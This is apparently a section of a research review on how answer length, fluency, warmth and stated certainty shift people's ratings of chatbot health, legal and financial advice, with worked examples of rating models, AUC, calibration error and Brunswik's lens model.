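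### The rating model

The analysis needs a term for correctness, a term for the cue and a term for their interaction:

**Rating = b₀ + b₁ × Correct + b₂ × Styled + b₃ × Correct × Styled + rater + question + error**

"Correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Styled" is 1 when the answer has the cue and 0 when it is plain. Suppose that a study produced these invented average ratings on a seven-point scale:

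| | Plain | Styled | Effect of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4.0 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| Correct | 4.6 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
| Effect of correctness | 0.6 | 0.6 | |

The four averages determine the four coefficients:

| Coefficient | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Average rating of a plain wrong answer | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| b₁ | Gain from being correct, for plain answers | 4.6 − 4.0 | 0.6 |
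| b₂ | Gain from the cue, for wrong answers | 4.9 − 4.0 | 0.9 |
| b₃ | Extra gain from the cue when the answer is correct | (5.5 − 4.6) − (4.9 − 4.0) | 0 |

The raters can tell correct answers from wrong ones, since correctness raises ratings by 0.6 points in either style. But style raises them by 0.9, so the styled wrong answer scores 4.9 and the plain correct one 4.6, a difference of b₂ − b₁, or 0.3 points.

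Such figures hold only for mistakes and styles like those in the test, so they don't show that people care more about style than about correctness in general. A more obvious error in the advice would raise b₁, and adding a second kind sentence might raise b₂.

When b₃ is zero, as here, the cue raises ratings of correct and wrong answers equally. The cue narrows the gap between those ratings if b₃ is negative and widens it if b₃ is positive. If b₃ is not zero, b₁ is the effect of correctness for plain answers only, and the average effect across both styles is b₁ + b₃/2.

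The effect of style can depend heavily on whether the advice is correct. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers in India followed 90% of the wrong advice from a chatbot with a friendly style, and nearly the same share of its correct advice. When the chatbot used an official style, they followed 90.5% of its correct advice and only 9.1% of the wrong advice.

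Interactions are also hard to detect. With independent ratings split equally among the four versions, b₃ has twice the standard error of an average effect, so detecting an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many ratings. A small study could therefore find no significant interaction even if the cue raises ratings of correct and wrong answers by different amounts.

The rater term accounts for people who give high scores to everything, and the question term accounts for questions whose answers all tend to score well. Huang and colleagues found much more variation between raters (a variance of 0.53) than between their 40 questions (0.07). Denecke and Gabarron had too few conversations to include a term for each one, so an unusual conversation could have distorted their results.

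The analysis should also let the effect of the cue vary from person to person, because an average effect near zero could hide strong, opposite reactions. Some caregivers in Huang and colleagues' study found warm wording comforting, while others called it fake or patronising and trusted the information less because of it.

Averages can also mislead when most ratings are near the top of the scale. If correct answers already score close to 7, style cannot raise them much further, and b₃ will look negative for that reason alone. Huang and colleagues used an ordinal model, which treats the ratings as ordered categories without assuming equal steps between them. This handles the problem better than averages do, but it is better still to use a scale that leaves room above most ratings.

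### Measuring discrimination and calibration

The gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers depends on the rating scale, so researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well ratings separate the two. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

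Suppose a rater estimates the chance that each of ten answers is right. The rater gives five of them 90%, and three of those are right. The other five get 60%, and two of those are right. The five correct and five wrong answers form 25 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher estimate in nine pairs, the lower in four, and the same in twelve. If each tie counts as half, the AUC is (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60.

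The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, which would make the result 0.36 and make the rater look worse than chance. Ties are common on five- and seven-point scales, so studies that use these scales should give each tie half credit.

Calibration is a different matter. A well-calibrated rater who says 90% is right about 90% of the time. To find the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the estimates into groups of similar confidence, take the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the differences according to the size of the groups:

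**ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|**

Here nₘ is the number of answers in group m, and N is the total. The invented rater was 90% confident in the first group, where 60% of the answers were right, and 60% confident in the second, where 40% were right. So ECE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.25.

Now suppose that warmer wording raises the rater's estimates to 100% and 70%. ECE rises to 0.35, but AUC stays at 0.60 because the order of the answers has not changed. Steyvers and colleagues found a similar pattern for length, using models from 2024 and earlier. Longer explanations made people more confident, but their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones stayed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest.

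AUC does fall when only some of the answers have the cue. If the four averages from the 2 × 2 example are treated as ratings of four single answers, the correct answer has the higher rating among the plain answers alone and among the styled answers alone, so AUC is 1 in each group. When all four are compared, the styled wrong answer has a higher rating than the plain correct one. This is one of the four pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, so AUC drops to 0.75. A cue can therefore reduce discrimination even when b₃ is zero.

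Expected calibration error (ECE) needs raters to estimate the probability that an answer is right, because a trust score of 5 out of 7 does not mean that the rater sees a 71% chance of this. ECE also treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so average confidence and average accuracy are worth reporting beside it.

### When a style effect is an error

None of these measures can show whether the 0.9 points for style in the example are a mistake, because the raters may have had good reasons for preferring the styled answers.

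Longer answers often contain more information. In many of the studies that Richter and colleagues reviewed, evaluators judged chatbot answers more complete or informative than doctors' answers. People also don't seem to reward length for its own sake, since the most common complaint among Huang and colleagues' caregivers was that an answer was too long. Certainty can be informative too, because an adviser who knows the subject usually has more reason to sound sure than one who is guessing. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only explanations whose stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

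Comfort and clarity are good in themselves. A parent who understands a chatbot's instructions can follow them, and a rater who gives extra credit for kindness has not made a mistake if the survey asks how good the answer is overall.

This defence is much weaker when raters are judging accuracy or deciding whether to act. "I'm sorry your back hurts" has no bearing on whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. Warmth could still be a valid cue if kind answers were usually more accurate.

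In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, people judge something they can't observe directly by looking at it through cues, as if through a lens. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the example of a tourist who estimates the heights of skyscrapers by counting floors and comparing nearby buildings. With advice, correctness is what people can't observe directly, and the cues include length, fluency, tone and warmth.

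The model uses the same cues in two equations. One predicts correctness, and its weights show how valid each cue is. The other predicts the ratings, and its weights show how much people use each cue. The correlation between ratings and correctness, which Brunswik called achievement, is then:

**rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rᵢ + C × √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rᵢ²))**

Rₑ measures how well the cues together predict correctness, and Rᵢ measures how closely the ratings follow the cues. G is the correlation between the two equations' predictions, so it is high when people give the cues roughly the right relative weights. C is the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained, and it will be above zero if, for example, raters know something about the subject that the cues do not capture.

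If C is zero, achievement cannot exceed Rₑ. Suppose that style predicts correctness only weakly, with Rₑ at 0.3. If raters weigh the cues well and fairly consistently, with G and Rᵢ both at 0.8, their ratings will correlate with correctness at 0.19, and perfect use of the cues would raise that only to 0.3.

People often use cues quite well. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 judgement tasks. They found an average achievement (the correlation between judgements and the true values) of 0.55, and an average G (how closely people's use of the cues matched the cues' actual linear relationship to the true values) of 0.81. G averaged 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues but 0.71 in tasks with more, and a chatbot's answer has far more than three.

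The cues in those tasks also predicted the correct answers well, with an average Rₑ of 0.79, and some of the tasks let people learn from feedback. Scholten and colleagues describe how people without prior knowledge tend to follow whichever cues stand out, and learn which cues are valid by finding out whether their judgments were right. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice may never find out whether it was right, so they may keep trusting a confident tone because it was a fair guide with doctors or friends, even if it works poorly with chatbots.

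A 2 × 2 experiment measures how much people rely on a cue such as warmth, but not how well that cue predicts correctness, which is its validity. The design sets validity to zero by making half of the warm answers correct and half wrong, so warmth doesn't predict correctness in the experiment, though it might elsewhere. To measure validity, researchers need a separate sample of answers that people receive from the chatbots they actually use.

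Researchers then have to code each reply in the sample for both correctness and style. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) checked replies against an answer key and classed their tone as hedged, qualified or assertive. The two coders agreed well on correctness, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.85. For tone, kappa was only 0.50 at first, but they reached full agreement after rereading the definitions and scoring again.

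For pairs of answers, there is a simple measure of validity. *Explain To Decide* (2023) defines it as the probability that option A is the better one, given that A has the cue and B does not:

**v = P(A better than B | A has the cue, B does not)**

If the longer answer is more accurate in 60 of 100 such pairs, v is 0.6. Small samples can make v look too high. A cue that is right in its only test gets a v of 1, but a Bayesian estimate that allows for the small sample gives about 0.67.

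If the longer answer is right in 60% of pairs and raters have only length to go on, their best strategy is to pick the longer answer every time, so picking it in more than 60% of pairs doesn't show that they overuse length. They overuse it if they are 90% sure of a choice that has a 60% chance of being right, or if they let length outweigh better evidence, such as a plain warning about bleeding. A study therefore needs raters' estimates of the chance that an answer is right, as well as their preferences.

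The test also needs to measure possible benefits directly. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends measuring comprehension or behaviour as well as stated preferences, and coding empathy, politeness, praise and unsupported endorsement separately. For the ibuprofen answers, researchers could test whether people remember the warning, whether they feel calmer, and what they decide to do. Warmth is a benefit if it makes people calmer without changing their decisions. But if it also leads more of them to take the tablet after reading the wrong answer, it exposes more people to a risk of bleeding, which a single score for overall quality would conceal.

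## Testing the effect of length

Length is the easiest cue to notice because raters can see it before they start reading. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people named length, clear language and a visible publication date among the things that matter when they judge health information.

The psychologist Shelly Chaiken distinguished two ways of processing a message. In systematic processing, people assess whether the arguments are sound. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as that a long message is probably well supported. People tend to use such rules when they don't care enough or know enough to weigh the arguments.

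Richard Petty and John Cacioppo (1984) tested a similar idea in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*. In one experiment, students read either three or nine arguments for a proposal, all strong or all weak. Some students expected the proposal to affect them and others did not. The number of arguments influenced students more when they did not expect to be affected, and the quality of the arguments influenced them more when they did.

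By this reasoning, length should sway a paid survey-taker judging advice to a stranger more than it sways a patient. But even a patient who cares a great deal may not know how warfarin works, and counting the reasons given may then be the best way they have to judge the advice.

People may also value long answers that they do not read in full. In one part of *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 11 people tried health chatbots, one of which tended to give long answers. They often scanned its answers for relevant information, while people who got shorter answers in an earlier part of the study more often read everything. When asked about length, the 11 still tended to say they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers.

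### An experiment with three lengths

Steyvers and colleagues (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) ran the most thorough experiment on length described here. They recruited 301 US residents through Prolific and used three models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

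In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations. In the second, 179 people read the nine styles of explanation, which combined three lengths with three statements of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"). The researchers gave the model no instruction about length for the long explanations and told it to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The third length gave only the answer and the degree of certainty, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

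| Model | Questions | Long (median words) | Short | Bare statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Exam | 115 | 34 | 9 |
| PaLM 2 | Exam | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

The model gave the same answer to a question in all nine styles, so a longer explanation could not make the answer more likely to be right. People were still more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations differed in their effect on confidence as if they did not. For short explanations and bare statements, the ratio was more than 100. These ratios measure the strength of the evidence for each difference, so they don't show which difference in confidence was larger.

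Longer explanations did not help people spot wrong answers, even though they gave readers more to check. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements. The data were about four times as likely if people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was equal in both conditions as if this ability differed.

Few participants knew enough to use the extra material. They also answered the exam questions themselves after seeing the model's answers, and they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject above 50% were not detectably better at telling GPT-3.5's right answers from its wrong ones.

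The explanations also differed in more than length, because the model wrote each version separately. One exam question is about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together, and the correct answer is their velocity. In the short, confident explanation, GPT-3.5 wrote that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is false. In the long one, it correctly wrote that momentum is conserved. In the short, unsure explanation, it gave velocity as the answer but then ended by calling a different option correct. Readers had good reason to trust the long explanation more than these two. One question can't show how common such errors were, but some of the effect of length may have come from better content.

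### Matching stated certainty to the model's confidence

Stated certainty also had a strong effect. For all three models, people were most confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure, less confident when it wrote "somewhat sure", and least confident when it wrote "not sure". The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to whether the answer was right, though it was reasonable for people to read them this way.

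A language model calculates a probability for each possible answer, and Steyvers and colleagues took the probability of the chosen answer as the model's internal confidence. For the trivia questions, they instead asked GPT-4o whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". This internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did when reading the ordinary explanations.

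The researchers then simulated what would happen if the wording matched the internal confidence, *p*. Their rule used two thresholds:

**"not sure" if p ≤ θ₁; "somewhat sure" if θ₁ < p ≤ θ₂; "sure" if p > θ₂**

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75. If the model's confidence in an answer was 0.70, the researchers kept the estimates of people who had read "somewhat sure" and discarded the rest. With the wording matched in this way, people's estimates improved on both discrimination and calibration error:

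| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination (AUC, higher is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| People, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| **Calibration error (ECE, lower is better)** | | | |
| Model's internal confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
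| People, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

The researchers matched the wording to the model's confidence only after the experiment, although the summary by UC Irvine (2025), their university, gives the impression that participants saw matched wording. They also picked the thresholds that worked best on the same data, which inflates the result. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, lower than 0.69 but still better than 0.59. A further experiment with 81 people supports the finding. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less sure, and matching gave AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

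Matched wording did not help people choose better answers to the exam questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know the right one. A patient who learns that a chatbot is unsure about taking ibuprofen with warfarin can at least call a pharmacist.

Exam and trivia questions differ greatly from requests for personal advice. Nobody's health or savings depended on the answers, and Petty and Cacioppo's results suggest that length may matter less to people with something at stake. The models are also old, and the researchers deliberately included many questions that these models were unsure about, so the share of wrong answers was high. A current chatbot would make far fewer mistakes on such questions, and its explanations might be more useful.

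### How long people want answers to be

People also rate longer answers higher in ordinary conversations. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher, after adjustment for other features and for which model wrote them. None of the other 11 features was as strongly linked to ratings.

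People also judged longer answers to be more factual. The density of numbers and names, a crude measure of factual content, was almost unrelated to how factual an answer seemed. People may have taken length as a sign of substance, though longer answers could also have contained more facts in total.

At least 24% of participants asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The true shares are probably higher, because the software that searched their comments missed most of these requests. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, so an average effect hides differences in taste.

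PRISM did not deliberately vary length, and the link between length and ratings was weaker (1.84 points) when both answers came from the same model. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial topics rather than advice. The median answer was only 57 words long, so the result may not hold for much longer answers. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), another study of older models, people slightly favoured the longer of two answers, but less so once the difference passed 100 words. The researchers suspected that some of the longest answers contained gibberish.

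In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked patients directly about length. They collected 200 real questions about bariatric (weight-loss) surgery in Germany and had GPT-4o and two specialists answer them. Then 189 patients rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The scale for length ran from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal.

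| | Doctors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Average characters per answer | 262 | 607 |
| Length (3 is ideal) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Clarity (5 is best) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Completeness (5 is best) | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Preferred | 18.5% | 64.9% |

Patients found the chatbot's answers slightly too long and the doctors' somewhat too short. If the length score rises steadily with the number of characters, the ideal length would be about 470 characters, which is closer to the chatbot's average than to the doctors'. This estimate is rough because the answers also differed in content.

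Another specialist, who did not know who had written the answers, judged the chatbot's and the doctors' answers similar in accuracy and completeness, but patients rated the chatbot's 1.1 points higher for completeness. Patients may have mistaken length for completeness, but they may also have needed explanations that a specialist does not. The specialist corrected 13 of the chatbot's answers and 9 of the doctors'. One of the chatbot's answers left out critical information, which could have endangered a patient.

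Length has made no visible difference in some other studies. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment on the flood-defence budget, the average length of the chatbot's answers to each participant did not predict how far the participant's confidence shifted, across the whole sample or within any of the four chatbot versions. In *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers*, people preferred the chatbot's advice although the lawyers had written more.

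Longer answers are sometimes better. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, assessors compared answers about hip replacement with a German clinical guideline. Each doubling of an answer's length multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 16. The researchers could not rule out that length itself had impressed the assessors, but GPT-4 received about the same accuracy ratings as GPT-4o with 20% fewer words. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers in clinical comparisons were systematically longer but no safer. Whether length is a good sign of quality seems to depend on the questions, the models and what counts as a good answer.

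### Reversing the length of legal drafts

Experiments on professional advice often vary length together with another feature, or don't vary it at all. Kapadia and colleagues, for example, compared three styles of financial advice rather than three lengths. A more direct test comes from law, but its raters were practising attorneys.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write drafts for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality: intermediate, good and excellent. Attorneys compared pairs of drafts and preferred the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. But the draft with the higher intended quality was longer in 99.3% of the pairs, so the attorneys could have picked it almost every time just by choosing the longer draft.

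To separate the effect of length from that of quality, the researchers kept each excellent draft and had the model rewrite the weaker one so that it was now longer than the excellent draft by as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent draft had 1,000 words and the weaker one 600, the new weaker draft would need about 1,400. Twelve of the original attorneys then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons with the new drafts. They preferred the excellent draft 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

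Yang and colleagues used a simple model to divide the original preference into a part that goes with length (L) and a remainder (Q), in percentage points:

**Before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3**

**After: 50 + Q − L = 43.7**

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2L = 26.6, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. By this estimate, about two-thirds of the excellent drafts' 20.3-point advantage was associated with length. The estimate is imprecise because there were so few attorneys, with a 95% confidence interval for L of 5.7 to 20.5.

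The attorneys may have been right to change their minds, because a language model given 1,400 words to fill may add useful analysis that makes the new draft better as well as longer. The equations also assume that reversing the lengths changed nothing else. In the original comparisons, attorneys were no more likely to prefer the better draft when it was a thousand words longer than when it was a few hundred words longer. Perhaps they noticed which draft was longer, but not by how much.

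It is unclear whether length would affect laypeople more than attorneys. Laypeople are less able to weigh legal arguments, so they might rely more on length, but they might also tire of a long legal document much sooner.

### Padding, detail and reasons

A researcher can lengthen an answer by repeating what it already says, by adding true and relevant facts, or by explaining why the advice is right. These are three different treatments, and they call for different conclusions. Here are 20-word additions of each kind to the short, correct answer about ibuprofen and warfarin ("Not without asking your doctor or pharmacist. Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding."):

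| Treatment | Addition |
|---|---|
| Padding | In other words, taking the two medicines together could lead to serious bleeding, so ask your doctor or pharmacist first. |
| True detail | Signs of bleeding include black stools, blood in your urine and large bruises, and any of them needs urgent care. |
| Reasons | Warfarin slows clotting, while ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and stop platelets from sealing the damage as they should. |

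Each addition takes the answer from 15 words to 35. If padding raises ratings of accuracy, the increase is rating inflation, because the reader has learned nothing new. The list of symptoms may deserve a higher rating, since it could get someone to hospital in time. If raters like the detail and dislike the repetition, a test that combines the additions could find no effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) also separates the amount of information in an answer from its quality, and finds that longer answers usually carry more information but aren't necessarily better.

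Padding an answer is the cleanest test of length, but it is hard to do without changing something else. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) warns that rephrasing an answer at greater length may change its fluency and style even when it adds no information. Real answers can also differ in length and difficulty at once, as in *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, where the chatbots' answers were longer and harder to read than the physicians'.

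*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), however, found no consistent link between the length of chatbot answers in real conversations and how hard they were to follow. In conversations about finance, when the chatbot's wording was hard to read, predicted misunderstanding fell as answers got longer, possibly because the extra words explained the difficult ones.

Shortening an answer is just as risky, because the model may leave out something important. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compared models' answers with and without a stored note that the user prefers short answers. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer fell from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items from 96% to 89%. Both models cut optional items more heavily, but a researcher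 who used such answers as the short versions would be varying completeness as well as length. It is safer to start from a short answer that experts have checked and add to it.

A good test also needs at least three lengths, because ratings may rise up to a point and then fall. A scale with the ideal in the middle, like the one Vedder and colleagues used, can show where that point is.

A test of the effect of reasons must include reasons in the wrong answers too. The wrong answer about ibuprofen could include the reason that "warfarin works on the blood and ibuprofen works on the muscle", lengthened to 20 words to match the sound reason. If sound and unsound reasons raise ratings equally, raters are responding to the presence of a reason. If only sound reasons raise ratings, raters are judging the content, and the longer answers are helping them tell good advice from bad.

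## Testing the effect of fluent wording and layout

"Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding" is much easier to read than "Concomitant administration of ibuprofen and warfarin can precipitate serious haemorrhage". Both sentences give the same warning, so if one seems truer, the wording is the reason.

Psychologists explain such differences in three steps. First, something such as familiar words or clear print makes the text easy to read. Second, the reader feels that ease but pays little attention to its cause. Third, the reader treats the feeling as evidence about whatever they are judging, so the claim seems true or its author seems clever.

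Treating a feeling of ease as a sign of truth is often reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve a higher rating for truth. But ease can also come from things unrelated to truth. *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2020) lists readable handwriting, fonts and the familiarity of a speaker's accent among the things that affect it.

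### Legible and repeated claims

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen. Red and blue text stood out clearly, while green, yellow and light blue text was harder to read. Students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the clearer ones more often.

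The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen clear statement would outscore a randomly chosen faint one about 54% of the time.

Repetition has a larger effect. People tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report larger effects, they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. At that size, a repeated statement would outscore a new one about 60% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis by Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), *The truth about the truth*, put the effect at 0.49.

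The effect varied widely between studies. Some of this variation was associated with the type of statement, the instructions people received when they first saw it, and how long they saw it.

A padded answer usually makes its main claim more than once, so if people rate it as more accurate, the cause could be the repetition rather than the length. A third version, padded to the same length with irrelevant filler, would help separate the two effects.

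Repetition has a larger effect when people judge a mix of repeated and new claims than when every claim is a repeat. An experiment that mixes easy-to-read and hard-to-read answers may therefore find a larger effect than ordinary users experience, since they mostly see one chatbot's answers, which are all about equally easy to read.

### Needlessly long words

Many writers expect difficult words to impress. Of 110 Stanford students whom Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, asked about their writing, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then ran five experiments on how readers react:

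| Students | Change to the text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | Longest synonyms from a thesaurus in university application essays | Support for admission (−7 to 7) fell from 0.67 to −2.1 |
| 39 | A simpler or more complex translation of Descartes | Author seemed more intelligent in the simpler one (6.5 against 5.6 when students knew the author's name) |
| 85 | Shorter synonyms in a sociology abstract | Author's intelligence rose from 4.26 to 4.80 out of 7 |
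| 51 | A hard-to-read font | Author's intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04 |
| 27 | Faded print from a printer low on toner | Author's intelligence rose from 4.0 to 5.0 |

The first three experiments changed the words. A thesaurus can suggest a word that doesn't quite fit, so the long-word essays may simply have been badly written. The more complex translation of Descartes may have been the work of a worse translator. The third experiment answers the thesaurus objection fairly well, because this time automatic word replacement made the text simpler and the ratings went up.

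The evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Oppenheimer reports all the main results as statistically significant, but for the font he used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass. With two-sided tests, his printed statistics give p-values of about 0.09, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.10 for the first four experiments (the usual threshold is 0.05). All four results are in the predicted direction, so the effect may well be real, but its size is very uncertain.

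He also tested whether difficulty in reading explained the lower ratings. It did in the first experiment, but the same test did not reach significance in the second and third. Long words may put readers off for other reasons too, such as making the author seem to be showing off.

The faded print had the opposite effect to the hard-to-read font. Oppenheimer's explanation is that everyone recognises a printer that is low on toner, so the students knew why the text was hard to read, ignored the difficulty and overcorrected in trying to be fair to the author. It is less clear why the odd font still counted against the author, since Oppenheimer had printed the instructions in it as well and the five students he interviewed knew that the author hadn't chosen it. Perhaps they knew where the font came from without realising that it was affecting their judgement.

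According to Oppenheimer, people under time pressure need a more obvious cause for the feeling that a text is easy to read before they discount it, while a less obvious cause is enough for people motivated to think carefully. Smooth wording, like length, may therefore sway a hurried paid rater more than it sways a patient.

### The same financial advice in three styles

The financial experiment by Kapadia and colleagues tested wording using the kind of advice people ask chatbots for. Its eight decisions included whether to share a flat, buy travel insurance, go to graduate school, pay off expensive debt, and keep a large stake in a single company.

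GPT-5.3 Instant, told to act as a neutral AI financial assistant, wrote the AI version of each recommendation. The researchers checked its answers, then wrote the expert and forum versions by hand, keeping the facts, figures, recommendation and main reasoning the same. The AI version was impersonal and full of if-then conditions. The expert version explained trade-offs and principles in a measured tone, and the forum version used slang, personal experience and rules of thumb.

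Each of the 285 participants rated one version of the advice for each of four decisions, which gave 1,140 sets of ratings. The researchers varied the source labels separately, showing 100 people correct labels, 92 people no labels and 93 people wrong ones, such as "Certified Financial Planner" above the AI version.

Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, report the results for each question separately. These are the differences from the AI style, in standard deviations:

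| Rating | Expert style | Forum style |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read and follow | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Clear reasoning | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Fits the person's situation | 0.39 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Knowledgeable source | 0.20 | −0.19 |
| High quality overall | 0.27 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Would trust it | 0.24 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Would follow it | 0.23 | 0.07 (not significant) |

The differences look modest in points. For overall quality, the expert style gained about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

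The forum style did worse than the expert style even though people found it just as easy to read, which suggests that ease of reading wasn't all that mattered. People rated its overall quality no higher than that of the AI style. They also thought its source knew less, which may have cancelled out the benefit of easy wording.

The experiment also shows that a readability formula can be a poor guide to how easy readers find a text. The AI versions scored 13.7, the expert versions 13.4 and the forum versions 7.7 on a formula that estimates the school grade needed to understand a text. Yet readers found the expert style much easier to follow than the AI style, and about as easy as the forum style. The formula doesn't measure how clearly a text orders its points or how well it explains a trade-off.

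Finally, participants ranked all three versions of the advice on a fifth decision. The expert style came first for 47.4%, the forum style for 29.1% and the AI style for 23.5%. The order was the same among people who saw no labels (47.8%, 31.5% and 20.7%), so the expert style's lead was not due to its label. But people disagreed a good deal, scoring only 0.065 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical rankings).

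When asked what had influenced their ranking, 65.6% of respondents mentioned clear reasoning, 60.0% ease of reading, and only 7.0% the displayed source. But people can't always tell what has influenced them, and an "expert" label raised ratings of the source's knowledge by 0.23 standard deviations compared with no label.

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* reports that wrong labels narrowed the expert style's lead in ratings of how well the advice fit the situation. But that analysis included 40 interactions between style and label, and only two were significant, the number expected by chance. *Trustworthy FinAInce* tested the interactions jointly for each outcome and found no sign of them. The safer conclusion is that sounding like an expert and having an expert's label each help, whether or not they occur together.

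So style can change ratings when the recommendation stays the same, and the AI style does not always rate higher. Real chatbots might have done better, as in the studies where people preferred them to doctors and lawyers, because the "AI style" here was particularly stiff. The researchers compared their texts with 24 real AI answers on similar topics. On their measure of formality, their AI versions scored 0.82, texts by real financial professionals 0.73, and the real AI answers 0.53. Their AI versions also contained no contractions, while the real AI answers had about one per hundred words.

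The experiment also cannot show that fluency made the difference, because the styles varied in voice, tone, structure and way of reasoning too. Every recommendation was meant to be sound, so testing whether people can tell good advice from bad would require adding bad advice. For example, a planner, a chatbot and a forum user could all tell someone to keep their life savings in one company's shares. The expert style might raise ratings of that advice as well, or it might make the flaw easier to see.

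### Why people preferred the harder legal text

Oppenheimer's results suggest that people should prefer simple legal advice. But in the experiments by Schneiders and colleagues, people who did not know the source preferred the chatbot's answers, which were harder to read according to the Lix index. Several explanations can reconcile these findings.

People may expect legal advice to sound legal. Oppenheimer suggests that readers judge complexity by what is normal for the kind of text, and that his results should reverse if readers came to associate difficult writing with intelligence. Someone who has never met a lawyer may well think that "statutory" sounds more expert than "by law". In that case the long words would raise the answer's rating even though they made it harder to read.

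The readability score may also understate how easy the chatbot's text was to follow. In the financial experiment, the AI and expert styles scored nearly the same but felt quite different to read.

Another possibility is that the long words were useful. Oppenheimer, who studied needless complexity, accepts that a long word may earn a better rating when it is the most precise one. For example, "listed building" has an exact meaning in planning law, so replacing it with "old building" would make the advice worse.

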